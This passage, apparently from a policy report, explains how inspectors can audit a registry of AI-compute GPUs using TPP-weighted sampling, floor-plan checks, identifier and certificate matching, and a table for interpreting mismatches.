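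In a fleet with several models, the inspector should give powerful GPUs a higher chance of selection. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample individual dollars instead of invoices, so that large invoices come up more often. For a registry, the steps would be:

1. Put all the packages in a list and keep a running total of their TPP.
2. Pick a random number between one and the total.
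3. Check the package at which the running total reaches that number.
4. Repeat until there are 299 picks.

Suppose a fleet has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 GB200 GPUs. If the operator has sold 1% of its total TPP in the form of GB200s, about 700 packages are missing. An ordinary random sample of 299 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. A sample weighted by TPP would have a 95% chance, and the operator couldn't lower that chance by choosing which model to sell.

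The inspector draws all these samples from the operator's list, so they can't reveal GPUs that the operator never registered. This is a serious gap for the November rule, because an operator near the limit has a reason to declare too little hardware. The inspector should therefore also pick slots from the floor plan, read the identifiers of the GPUs there and look for their entries. A hidden room wouldn't be on the plan, which is one reason to look at the electricity meter. At a site with only four or five declared racks, the inspector can check every GPU instead of sampling.

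### What an inspector should match

For each GPU that the inspector visits, the registry supplies a rack, a slot, a board serial number, a UUID (the GPU's own number) and the fingerprint of its certificate. The inspector should compare these with:

- **The labels.** The rack and tray labels show whether the inspector is in the right place, and the board label shows whether the right board is in the tray.
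- **The reported numbers.** The inspector runs the maker's software and compares the UUID and board serial number with the entry. The part number confirms the model.
- **The signed answer.** The inspector sends a random number from the regulator and checks that the GPU's reply comes with the certificate on file.

Reading the board label takes longest because somebody has to remove the tray, which interrupts any job running on it. This should become easier, as NVIDIA says the cable-free trays in its Rubin racks take five minutes to assemble, compared with nearly two hours for the Blackwell trays.

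If one of the three doesn't match, the other two usually suggest why.

| Board label | Reported UUID | Signed answer | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Right certificate | The registered GPU is present | None |
| Matches | Matches | None | An old or broken GPU, or a dummy | Try it in another server, or send it to the maker |
| Matches | Matches | Another GPU's certificate | A substitute, with software that reports a false number | Find out where the other GPU should be |
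| Differs | Matches | Right certificate | A new board or a changed label | Ask for the repair record |
| Matches | Differs | Right certificate | A typing error or altered software | Correct the entry and check the software |

Even at an honest site, if 2% of GPUs are out of order on the day, about six of the 299 won't respond. The inspector has to see each of them in person, in addition to the 59 random visits. If the operator could just report unresponsive GPUs as broken, it could say the same of stolen ones, and the 95% figure would no longer hold.

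When an inspector can't travel, the operator could show the silent GPUs by video. Avellar warns that operators can stage or manipulate video inspections, including with AI-generated video, so a video should count for less than a visit. The inspector could also ask the operator to keep the GPUs in a sealed box until somebody can examine them, or to send them to the maker, which may be able to read the ECIDs burned into their dies.
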